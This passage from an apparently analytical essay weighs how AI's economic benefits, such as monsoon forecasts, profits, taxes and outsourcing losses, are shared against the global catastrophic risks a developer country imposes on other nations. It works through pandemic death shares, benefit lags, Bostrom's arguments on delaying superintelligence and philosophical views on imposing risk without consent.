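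Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested the models against the simplest alternative, assuming that the rains will come on their average date. Up to 15 days ahead, most models were about two days more accurate in India's main monsoon region. Beyond that, most were no better than the average date, although some remained useful up to about three weeks ahead. In 2025 the rains reached southern India early and then stalled for almost three weeks, and both chosen models predicted the pause.

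The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the Chicago forecasting project, says such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. He made this estimate before the team had surveyed the farmers. A later government phone survey in two states found that between 31% and 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025). The survey didn't show how much they earned by doing so.

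The evidence on earnings comes mostly from an older forecast by the Potsdam Institute in Germany. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomised 250 villages in Telangana and found that farmers who got the forecast changed their crops, acreage and spending, and were better off overall. According to a review by the Innovation Commission (2025), those who learned that the season would be longer than they expected spent 34% more before the harvest. But the same review cites a text-message service in Maharashtra that had no effect on what farmers did. The World Bank figure of $560 in savings per farmer in Telangana, which EPIC India quotes, is the most that some farmers saved, not an average.

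This benefit is likely to last because India can now produce the forecasts without help. Its weather agency launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). American scientists expect the wider project to reach 30 countries (*India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*). However, weather models are small, specialised systems, and a European organisation built one of the two that India used. The forecasts add to the total benefit to outsiders, but they provide little evidence of what outsiders gain from the next frontier model.

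Much less is known about how long the other gains last. The Kenyan health trial followed patients for two weeks, and the Nigerian students took their last test at the end of the same school year as their lessons. All of these chatbot trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models. A newer tutor would surely make fewer mistakes, but power cuts would still interrupt its lessons.

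### What users keep and what owners take

The surplus from using AI is its value to the user minus the cost of supplying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI check of a patient's notes is worth 50 cents to a clinic, costs the AI company 3 cents to provide, and sells for 4 cents. The surplus is 47 cents. The clinic keeps 46 cents, and the company's owners keep 1 cent, or about 2% of the surplus.

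This example seems plausible given past innovation. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the surplus from innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices. Innovators captured around 7% at first, and rivals then competed away roughly a fifth of the remaining profit each year.

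It's tempting to conclude that 98% of the benefit of AI will go to outsiders. But Nordhaus divided the surplus between firms and their customers, and many of those customers live in the developer country. Some of the firms' owners also live abroad. The developer country's share of the benefit is

*b* = *s* × *o* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

Here *s* is the share of the surplus that owners keep, *o* is the fraction of their profits that stays in the developer country, and *h* is that country's share of the users' gains.

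Suppose Americans own 80% of the companies and users gain in proportion to their income, so that Americans get 26% of users' gains. If we also value lives in proportion to income, the American share of the expected loss, *r*, is 26%. The last column uses the same curves as before, where the best level of AI development for the world is 5.

| Share of the surplus that owners keep | American share of the benefit | Level of development the United States would choose |
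|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 27% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 37% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 53% | 6.7 |

If Nordhaus's figure holds for AI, profits shift very little of the benefit toward the developer country, though they would matter a great deal if owners kept half of it. But even with no profits, the United States would get 26% of the benefit in this example, because Americans have the money to use AI more. For the same reason, we can't infer from a small profit share whether people in Malawi benefit.

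The price of AI has fallen, much as one would expect from Nordhaus's work. Companies bill for AI by the token, a fragment of a word. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Competition from open-weight models helps keep prices down.

Profits further up the supply chain have been much larger. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for AI, kept more than half of its revenue as profit in the year to January 2025. AI companies pass some of the cost of chips on to users, so a clinic in Nairobi that uses AI indirectly contributes to Nvidia's profit. Some of the money also goes to other countries, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips and South Korean companies supply much of the memory.

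Nordhaus's figure is also an average over a whole economy and half a century, and AI could be different. A company that used its best model to build the next one might get so far ahead that no competitor could undercut its prices. It might also keep that model for itself and compete with its former customers, for example by designing drugs instead of selling AI to drug companies. The low prices of older models would then be a poor guide to who gains from the newest ones.

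### Where the profits are taxed

Governments abroad could recover part of the owners' profits through tax, but current rules make this difficult. A country usually taxes a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or other taxable presence there. An AI company can serve millions of people in Kenya from a data centre in another country.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies can also avoid tax by moving their most valuable assets on paper. A company can transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then have its other branches pay that subsidiary to use the software. This shifts profits to the low-tax country, so the countries where the customers live lose tax revenue. The developer country can lose revenue too, although shareholders there still own the profits.

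Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which each government would charge on AI use in its own country. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer in Ghana $1 for tokens would owe Ghana 10 cents. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, because AI companies could otherwise under-report them. The tax would apply only to final users, so a business that buys AI to produce something else would not pay it. Models that people run on their own computers would be hard to tax this way.

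Such a tax may not take much from foreign owners. If competition has pushed the price close to cost, the company will have to pass most of the tax on to its customers, and Ghana will mainly be taxing its own citizens. That might still be useful, as many countries charge VAT on foreign digital services, but it doesn't increase what the country gains from AI. The tax would capture foreign profits only where a company has enough market power to earn them.

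The developer country may also retaliate. Canada planned a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, but dropped it in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues recognise that an AI superpower could try to veto a token tax in the same way. Ghana would probably find such pressure harder to resist than Canada, a rich neighbour of the United States with a large market.

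*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how productive AI must become before government revenue from it could fund payments to everyone totaling 11% of GDP, about the size of a universal basic income. If the American government captures about 15% of the income from AI, the technology has to become 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks it can do. If the government captures a third, 3.2 times is enough. For payments totaling 5% of GDP, the figures fall to 3.3 and 1.9.

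These figures are for a country that owns much of the AI industry. A government can't collect a third of profits in tax when they are booked in another country, so most other countries would need far more productive AI to fund the same transfer. Nayebi also finds that competition shrinks the profits available to tax. That is a trade-off for the United States, but a country that owns none of the companies has little reason to want them to be profitable and should usually prefer lower prices.

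Governments can also buy shares in AI companies. Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, whose public funds earn investment returns for the state. Norway's fund owns roughly 1.5% of all shares in the world's listed companies, including Nvidia, so Norwegians share in AI profits without taxing any AI company. This option suits countries that already have savings, since a government that struggles to pay its nurses is unlikely to buy many shares.

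### The export work AI replaces

A country can get AI almost for free and still lose from it, if AI makes what the country sells less valuable. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that this could happen to much of the developing world. Poor countries' main advantage in trade is cheap labour, which labour-saving technology makes less valuable. Their exports then fall in price relative to their imports. Korinek and Stiglitz also worried that AI would favour a few dominant firms, most of them in rich countries.

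Investment could make the loss worse. Suppose a company is deciding whether to open a support centre with 1,000 staff in Manila or pay for AI in a data centre in Virginia. If the AI is good enough, the money goes to Virginia. The Philippines loses the wages as well as the offices, training and contact with foreign clients that the centre would have brought. IMF economists modelled this effect with robots in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020) and found that rich countries could draw in so much capital that poorer ones fell further behind.

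The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* extends the worry from services to factories. Many countries became richer by moving farm workers into export manufacturing, but factories now need fewer people. The article cites an estimate that automation could eliminate as many as 60% of the jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. That is a worst case, and sewing soft cloth has long been difficult for machines. The jobs that chatbots and coding agents threaten most directly are in call centres and software, which had seemed to offer another way to grow.

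The losses had not shown up in the national totals by 2025. According to its trade body, India's technology industry exported about $224 billion of services in the year to March 2025, nearly 6% of GDP, and employed 5.8 million people, about 126,000 more than the year before. The Philippine outsourcing industry was also still growing. It earned about $38 billion in 2024, roughly 8% of GDP, and employed about 1.8 million people.

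One warning sign came in July 2025, when Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest technology company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. The company blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason. Total employment can also hold up while companies hire fewer graduates for the work they once started with, such as testing code or answering simple complaints. And figures from 2025 are limited evidence about competition from the more capable AI agents of 2026.

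Suppose AI forces Philippine outsourcing companies to cut their prices by a fifth and they sell the same amount of work. By a rough estimate, the country would lose about 1.6% of GDP, and AI would have to raise output in the rest of the economy by about 1.8% to make up for it. In India, the same price cut would lead to a loss of about 1.1% of GDP, which a 1.2% gain in the rest of the economy would offset.

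Those gains are possible if AI becomes useful in shops, farms and government offices, but the trials in Kenya suggest that they won't come automatically. The price cut, by contrast, could come as soon as clients renew their contracts. It isn't a loss to the world as a whole, because an American insurer that pays less for its call centre gains what the Philippines loses. But it moves part of the benefit from outsiders to the developer country, which raises *b*.

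The outcome could also be much better. If support and software become cheaper, foreign clients may buy more of them, and Indian companies can use AI to take on work that was once too complex or expensive. Programmers in middle-income countries already use AI heavily. An Indian company that can deliver twice as much code with the same staff may gain customers, unless those customers use AI to produce the code themselves.

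### What the projections assume

The best-known projection by country group comes from an IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025). The economists estimate what share of each country's work AI could affect, which is higher in countries with many office jobs. They adjust for the country's readiness to use AI, including its infrastructure and skills, and for its access to chips, data and models, then put these estimates into a model of world trade and production.

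In one model, AI speeds up growth in low-income countries, but its effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice as large. Better preparation for AI and access to it would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 4% in advanced economies and 2% everywhere else. About 14% of the world's people live in advanced economies, including about 4% in the United States. Measured in wellbeing, as before, Americans would get about 7% of the benefit. That is close to the estimates from earlier technologies, and again nearly twice the American share of deaths in a worldwide catastrophe.

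The total economic gain from AI is far less certain than how it will be split. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world GDP range from 1% to 45%. At the low end, losing one export industry could wipe out a poor country's gain. At the high end, even a country that got a quarter of the average percentage gain would be more than 10% richer.

A GDP projection can also overstate what a country's people gain. Malaysia's GDP, for example, includes the profits of an American-owned data centre there, even though those profits belong to shareholders abroad. It already excludes what Malaysians pay for an American chatbot, because that is an import. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) warns that countries with weak, fossil-fuelled power systems could host data centres for the rest of the world and get more pollution but little of the income.

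UNDP, the UN's development agency, is more pessimistic than the IMF economists about what will happen without new policies. It argues that the countries least able to use AI are also the least able to absorb the disruption. In Asia and the Pacific, about three quarters of urban residents and more than four fifths of rural residents can't do a simple sum in a spreadsheet. In UNDP's sample, 4.7% of women's jobs are highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4% of men's.

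Andersson Lipcsey (2024) similarly argues in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* that a country's companies become less competitive if AI arrives slowly, but workers may lose their jobs before the government can retrain or support them if it arrives very fast. Britain went through something like this early in the industrial revolution, when output per worker rose quickly between 1790 and 1830 while real wages stagnated. A national gain can therefore take decades to reach ordinary workers.

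### Which countries come out ahead

Rich countries outside the United States should gain the most. People in Norway and Singapore use AI heavily, have the skills to benefit from it and own shares in the companies that sell it. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also earn money by supplying the chips, memory and machines that AI needs. In some of these countries, the net benefit per person could approach that of the United States, and in a few it might exceed it while the building boom lasts.

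Large middle-income countries such as Brazil and Indonesia have many users and export little of the work that AI replaces, so they will probably gain too, though less. India's outcome is harder to predict. Its software exports are at risk, but its home market is so large that modest gains in farming, health and schooling could outweigh the loss, and the monsoon forecasts show that its government can deliver such gains at scale. The gains would go mostly to farmers and patients, while young graduates in cities like Bangalore would bear the losses.

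The Philippines is among the countries most likely to lose, at least for a few years, because it depends more on outsourcing and its call centres are easier to automate than complex software projects. Smaller countries that hoped to follow it may lose the chance to build an outsourcing industry at all, a loss that won't appear in export statistics.

For the poorest countries, the net effect so far is probably positive but very small. Few people in Chad or Burundi use AI, and few have jobs that AI could replace. Open weather models and cheap tools for clinics could increase the benefit, even if no one there pays an AI company.

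## How the risk reaches other countries, and what delay does to the balance

An AI catastrophe could reach other countries within hours or months, while many of AI's benefits take years to arrive. This delay weakens the offset, and less intensive use weakens it more. If other countries get the benefits ten years late and use them about half as intensively, a self-interested developer country will take steps that bring the world as little as 42 cents of benefit for each dollar of expected loss. If the benefits arrive within months and people everywhere use them equally, the benefits to other countries nearly offset the risk they bear.

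### How fast the harm arrives

Extinction would not come later to countries that adopt AI more slowly. If an AI system that nobody could switch off killed everyone, people in Chad would die along with people in California, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. Being poor, remote or offline would not protect a country. Americans would make up 4% of the dead, the same as their share of the world's population.

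A pandemic takes longer to spread, but it still spreads faster than the medicines against it. Doctors in Wuhan saw the first known Covid-19 cases in December 2019, and Ghana confirmed its first cases on 12 March 2020. Ghana's first vaccines from COVAX arrived more than 11 months later, which was unusually quick for a new medicine.

Malicious software can spread worldwide within days, as the WannaCry worm did in May 2017 when it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including hospitals in Britain, hadn't installed it. According to the Transformer article *Yoshua Bengio*, which covers the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, advances in AI have heightened the threat of new biological weapons, and attackers increasingly use AI in real cyberattacks.

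Some harms depend on adoption. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of internet use in Myanmar, which rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to roughly 44% in 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn money, but others used the same platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. A country with hardly any AI users has little to fear from a manipulative chatbot, but an engineered virus threatens it as much as any other country, and perhaps more.

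### Who died in past pandemics

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed a far larger share of people in poor countries than in rich ones. *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923* gives excess deaths (those above the normal number) of 4.39% of the population in India, 0.39% in the United States and 0.2% in Denmark. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006) found that death rates differed more than 30-fold between countries, and that income explained much of the difference. It estimates that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96% of them in the developing world.

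That would make the American share of the loss, *r*, much smaller than 4%. Americans made up about 30% of the rich world's population in 2004. If they had suffered 30% of the rich world's deaths, they would have accounted for 1.2% of deaths worldwide.

Covid-19 deaths followed a different pattern. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimate 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, including 932,000 in the United States. The American deaths were 6.3% of the total, well above the country's share of the world's population. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a higher American figure, 1.13 million, but also a higher world total, so the American share is again about 6%.

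The death shares in this table come from PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. The population shares are approximate.

| Countries by income | Share of the world's people | Share of excess deaths, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle | 43% | 53% |
| Low | 9% | 4% |

The poorest countries seem to have suffered less from Covid-19, mostly because their people are young and the disease mainly killed the old. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) used age, sex and existing illnesses to predict the share of infected people who would die in each region. The predicted share ranged from 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They warn that the figures for poorer regions are lower bounds, since the death rates behind them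 come from countries with advanced health systems.

The low count may also be partly due to missing records. Only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region had monthly national death records that Msemburi and colleagues could use, so they used a model to estimate deaths in most of the rest. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools 20 studies, estimates about 35 excess deaths per 100,000 people in Africa, but the margin of error runs from 42 fewer deaths than normal to 113 more.

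Once adjusted for age, excess deaths were generally lower in richer countries. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.69 between age-adjusted excess deaths and GDP per head in a selection of countries. The gap also grew as the pandemic went on. *Mortality in Four Waves of COVID-19 Is Differently Associated with Healthcare Capacities* found that death rates at the peaks of the second and third waves were less than 30% of the first-wave rate in high-income places, but 135% of that rate in low-income ones. Rich countries were learning to treat the disease, and patients elsewhere were slow to benefit from that knowledge.

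An engineered virus might not spare the young. The 1918 virus killed many healthy adults in their twenties and thirties, and someone who designed a pathogen to cause as many deaths as possible would have no reason to copy Covid-19's age pattern. Against such a virus, poor countries would lose the protection of their young populations, which is their main one, and still have too few nurses, oxygen supplies and hospital beds. The 1918 figures are probably a better guide than those from Covid-19, though one pandemic from a century ago is weak evidence.

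### Islands and closed borders

Isolation protected some countries well from Covid-19. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021. After adjusting for age, islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. The five places whose governments set out to keep the virus out or eliminate it (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) averaged about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent sign that strict borders had hurt economic growth.

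Islands that kept their borders closed for longer had fewer deaths, but there was no such benefit for countries with land borders. The effect also weakened when Boyd and colleagues accounted for government corruption, which suggests that border closures work best where officials can enforce them.

New Zealand shows why isolation matters for the offset. It didn't invent a Covid-19 vaccine, and it started vaccinating later than Britain or the United States, but few of its people died before they could be vaccinated. A country that can keep a catastrophe out loses much less from a long delay than one that can't. But few outsiders have that protection, and no border would keep out a hostile AI system that was already running on computers everywhere.

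### Attacks on power, banks and hospitals

Poor countries may be less exposed to cyberattacks than rich ones because they depend less on computers. When a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, airlines on several continents cancelled flights. China was largely unaffected because few organisations there used the software.

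Older equipment can help too. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the supply back on by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours. Restoration might have taken much longer on a grid with no manual controls.

This protection is weakest in countries that have moved their systems online without the staff to defend them. In April 2022 a criminal gang locked computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the country did without its normal tax and customs systems for weeks. Its president declared a national emergency. A richer country could have suffered the same attack but would probably have had more specialists to respond. A poor country with few electrical engineers could wait much longer for power to return after an attack on its grid, and a hospital there may have no fuel for its generator.

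Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make wars more damaging, and many outsiders live near a war. Africa alone had around 31 armed conflicts involving a state in 2020. An AI tool that helps militias plan attacks would do little harm in a country without militias, such as Norway.

*r* depends on the kind of catastrophe. It is 4% for extinction, perhaps a little over 1% for a pandemic like that of 1918, and about 6% for one like Covid-19. In a worldwide cyberattack, Americans could easily suffer a disproportionate share of the deaths, since so much of their country runs on software. The smaller *r* is, the less reason the United States has to prevent the harm out of self-interest.

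### What a late benefit is worth

A benefit that arrives late is worth less for two reasons. People generally prefer to have good things sooner, and a catastrophe might happen while they are waiting. If *L* is the lag in years, *d* the yearly discount rate and *h* the yearly chance of catastrophe, the value of a late benefit relative to the same benefit now is

e^(−(*d* + *h*)*L*)

The chance that the catastrophe comes first is 1 − e^(−*hL*). With *d* at 2% and *h* at 1%, the results are as follows.

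| Lag | Value relative to a benefit received now | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.99 | 0.25% |
| Ten years | 0.74 | 9.5% |
| 45 years | 0.26 | 36% |

The longest lag is the historical average for new technologies. If AI's benefits took that long, they would fail to arrive more than a third of the time. A lag of three months, which is closer to how quickly people abroad can use a new chatbot, hardly matters.

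A discount rate of 2% is within the usual range. Bostrom uses 1.5% and 3% in models of when to launch superintelligence. Some philosophers would set *d* at zero when lives are at stake, because a death in ten years is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. That would make the ten-year factor 0.90.

The 1% for *h* is much harder to defend. Many AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. A 10% chance spread over the next ten years is about 1% a year, but spread over fifty years it is only 0.2%. Many experts would therefore accept the 1% assumption, while many others would call it far too high.

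The formula also treats the danger as the same every year, which may be wrong. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* separates state risk, which accumulates while the world stays in a dangerous situation, from transition risk, which comes once, at the launch of a new system. If nearly all the danger comes at the launch, Americans and outsiders face it together, before either has received much of the benefit. Outsiders who survive are then fairly safe while they wait, and the lag reduces the value of their benefits only through discounting.

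Neither *d* nor *h* includes ordinary deaths. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts deaths in 2023 at 61 million, about 0.75% of the world's people, so some of those now waiting for a new medicine will die of something else first. This makes no difference to the calculation if the aim is to help whoever lives in Nigeria in ten years. If the benefit has to reach the people who bear the risk today, the ten-year factor falls from 0.74 to 0.69.

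### A worked balance

To illustrate with assumed inputs, suppose AI's benefits would be worth the same to every person if they arrived everywhere at once. Americans are 4% of the world's people, so the American shares of the benefit, *b*, and of the loss, *r*, are both 0.04. The United States then has no bias towards risk.

Now suppose outsiders receive the benefits ten years late and use them 53% as intensively, the average for developing countries in the historical data. Each outsider's benefit shrinks to

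0.74 × 0.53 = 0.39

of what it would have been. Outsiders as a group had 0.96 of the original benefit and keep 0.377. Americans still have their 0.04, so the world's benefit falls to 0.417 of the original, and the American share of it rises to

*b* = 0.04 / 0.417 = 0.096

Under the offset condition, a self-interested country stops taking further steps where *b*B′ = *r*R′. With *b* at 0.096 and *r* at 0.04, it accepts steps whose benefit to the world is only about 42% of their expected loss.

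The United States develops AI to the same level with or without the lag, because Americans get the same benefit and run the same risk. But the rest of the world would want it to stop at a lower level. With the curves from the earlier examples, the United States still stops at a development level of 5, while the best level for the world drops from 5 to 2.9 because most of the benefit now arrives late or goes unused.

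The loss falls on outsiders. At level 5, their net gain shrinks by more than nine tenths, from 24 with an even spread of benefits to about 2. They are still slightly better off than with no AI, but they would gain 5.3 if development stopped at level 2.9.

The illustration is too pessimistic about other rich countries. People in Norway and Singapore don't wait ten years for AI or use it only half as much as Americans do. About 10% of the world's people live in advanced economies outside the United States. If they get the full benefit immediately, and only the 86% who live outside advanced economies face the delay and the lower use, the figure of 42% rises to 48%.

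With a three-month lag and equal intensity of use, outsiders keep 99% of their original benefit, and *b* is 0.0403. The United States would refuse any step whose benefit to the world was less than 99% of its expected loss. For practical purposes, the offset holds in its incentive sense, although rivalry with China could still push both countries too far.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the ten-year lag and 53% intensity, then changes one thing at a time. A figure of 100% in the last column would mean no bias.

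| Assumption | American share of the benefit | Lowest world benefit accepted, relative to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year lag, 53% intensity | 9.6% | 42% |
| Lag cut to three months | 7.3% | 54% |
| Intensity raised to 100% | 5.3% | 75% |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe cut to zero | 8.8% | 46% |
| American share of the loss 6.3%, as with Covid-19 | 9.6% | 66% |
| American share of the loss 1.2%, as with a repeat of 1918 | 9.6% | 13% |

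The kind of catastrophe matters most. If AI's main danger is a pandemic like that of 1918, the United States would accept steps that harm the world nearly eight times as much as they benefit it. Even with no lag and equal use, the United States would receive 4% of the benefit and bear 1.2% of the loss, so spreading the benefits evenly would not remove the bias. People who worry mainly about extinction can set this problem aside, because in an extinction *r* must equal the American share of the world's population.

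Intensity of use is the next most important factor, well ahead of the lag. Using a technology 53% as intensively reduces outsiders' benefits as much as waiting 21 years for it. Helping people in poorer countries get as much out of AI as Americans do would therefore increase the offset more than giving everyone access to a chatbot on the day it launches, but it would take longer and involve schools, clinics and electricity.

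The yearly chance of catastrophe, which is the number people argue about most, barely affects the bias over ten years. A higher risk also threatens Americans, so it makes them more careful for their own sake. The yearly chance does greatly affect how much AI development anyone should want.

These figures also don't show how much benefits differ. A chatbot has almost no lag but very unequal use, so it is closest to the second row. A drug that reaches nearly every patient after ten years is closer to the third. With the internet's lag of six years and intensity of 44%, the same calculation gives 39%.

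### If AI itself comes later

Slowing AI down also means more people die. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient who can wait for a more skilful surgeon but might die in the meantime. On this view, asking a developer country to stop sooner for the sake of outsiders may lead to many of those outsiders dying of diseases that AI could have cured.

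In Bostrom's models, the best delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research works quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly works, waiting achieves little and people might as well launch soon. The longest delays make sense when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, and these are usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high.

This rough calculation makes the generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death in a country as soon as people there could use it fully. For people with immediate access, a year's delay would then save more lives than it loses if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, the share of people who die in a year.

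Outsiders who would get the treatments ten years late, and use them 53% as intensively as Americans, lose only 39% as much from the same delay. They should accept the delay for a cut in extinction risk of about 0.3 points, because extinction would kill them too and they have less to gain from hurrying.

Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, saving 5% of each population in expectation. Americans with immediate access to AI's benefits would lose 7.5% of their population to the delay, so they should refuse it. Outsiders would lose about 3%, so they should want it. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by only one point, the case that Barnett rejects, would leave both groups worse off.

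According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, that is the ten-year delay in the example. The proposal is good for outsiders only if it would cut the risk by more than about 3 points, and nobody knows how to measure that.

The income lost to a delay could change the answer. If AI would make poor countries 2% richer, a ten-year delay costs each person there about a fifth of one year's income, which is small next to a 5% chance of losing the rest of their life. But if AI would raise growth by several percentage points a year for decades, a delay would leave everyone much poorer at every later date than they might have been. The poor would then have a strong reason to refuse the delay, provided the growth reached them.

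Bostrom adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average, even though they are younger, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. But a person with only a few years left gains nothing from a cure that takes ten years to reach the local clinic.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's conclusion altogether and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people alive.

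Even a delay that outsiders should want could backfire, and Bostrom lists ways this might happen. Companies could move their work to countries with weaker rules, or governments could exempt their armed forces, which would shift research towards weapons. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly and dangerously when the pause ends. Outsiders would be exposed to all of these risks but could prevent few of them.

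Bostrom prefers reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, so that researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. This would suit other countries only if they could trust the country with the system to stop and test it, even with a rival perhaps a few months behind.

Bostrom points out, however, that if other medical progress were about to cut death rates sharply, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safer superintelligence. Some of that progress could come from specialised AI. In poor countries, much of it needs no new discoveries, since people there still die of malaria, tuberculosis and HIV because they lack drugs that already exist. Getting those drugs to patients would reduce the number who die because superintelligence came later.

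## Whether benefits can compensate for a risk imposed without consent

AI's benefits can justify exposing people to some risk without their consent, provided those people actually receive the benefits, get a fair share of them and face no more danger than the benefits require. AI doesn't yet meet these conditions for most people outside the countries that develop it. There is also a good case that everyone has a claim to share in AI's benefits, whether or not they bear its risks. If so, a country that develops AI can't use those benefits to excuse risks it could have avoided. Governments in poorer countries mostly ask for access to AI and a say in its global governance, which doesn't amount to accepting the risk.

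### Risks nobody agreed to

Almost everyone lives with risks they never agreed to. Each driver in Stockholm slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian there will die, without asking the pedestrian's permission. Most people put up with such risks because they also travel, heat their homes and buy goods that arrive by lorry.

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm still violates someone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that if any chance did, nobody could drive in a town where other people live. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same result, because any resident could veto any car. Nozick also saw no principled cut-off. People who think that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights don't recognise a minimum size of harm, so they can't easily justify a minimum probability.

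The best argument for the offset in its moral sense is that people already can't veto some risks that others impose on them. If a woman in Nairobi can't veto her neighbours' cars, it isn't obvious why she should be able to veto an AI model in California. A veto would also let one objector deny a new malaria drug to millions who want it.

But she has some control over traffic. She can vote for lower speed limits, sue a careless driver and drive a car herself. She has little chance of doing anything similar about an American AI company. The comparison with traffic shows that a lack of consent doesn't by itself make it wrong to impose a risk, but not how much benefit is enough or who has to receive it.

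### Gains that could pay the losers

Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change that helps some people and hurts others is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of its grain tariffs, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Kaldor thought that whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was a political question.

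In case A of the first section, the developer country could have paid outsiders for their loss of 25 and still kept 40. Its decision therefore passes the test even if the outsiders receive nothing, because passing requires only that the world's total gain be positive.

Hicks (1939) wrote in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that governments had usually carried out reforms without paying the losers, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation, but didn't think that losers should always receive it. With inventions in particular, he thought people could reasonably have allowed for the danger to their livelihoods. That argument might apply to a call-centre company in Manila that loses business to a chatbot, but it is much less convincing for someone who dies in an engineered pandemic.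 Vilfredo Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, according to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) in *Pareto's compensation principle*. He held that compensation should count only if the losers actually receive it.

The test can also approve a change and then approve reversing it, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. With risks to poor people, it is more likely to reject both imposing the risk and removing it, because they may demand far more to accept a danger than they could afford to pay to avoid it.

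In an invented example, a new AI system is worth $1,000 per outsider to the developer country, and each outsider would want $3,000 to accept the risk from it but could pay only $200 to prevent it. Building the system fails the test, because the developer country's $1,000 gain doesn't cover the $3,000 each outsider would want. Once the system exists, shutting it down fails too, because the $200 each outsider could pay doesn't cover the developer country's $1,000 loss. The result depends on whether outsiders start with a right to safety or the developer country starts with a right to build, which is the moral question the test was supposed to avoid.

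### Hansson's test

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks when something else can override that right. He rejects the usual method of adding up everyone's benefits and risks, because a polluting factory might benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear all the health risk and get little of the money. But a rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive to the shops.

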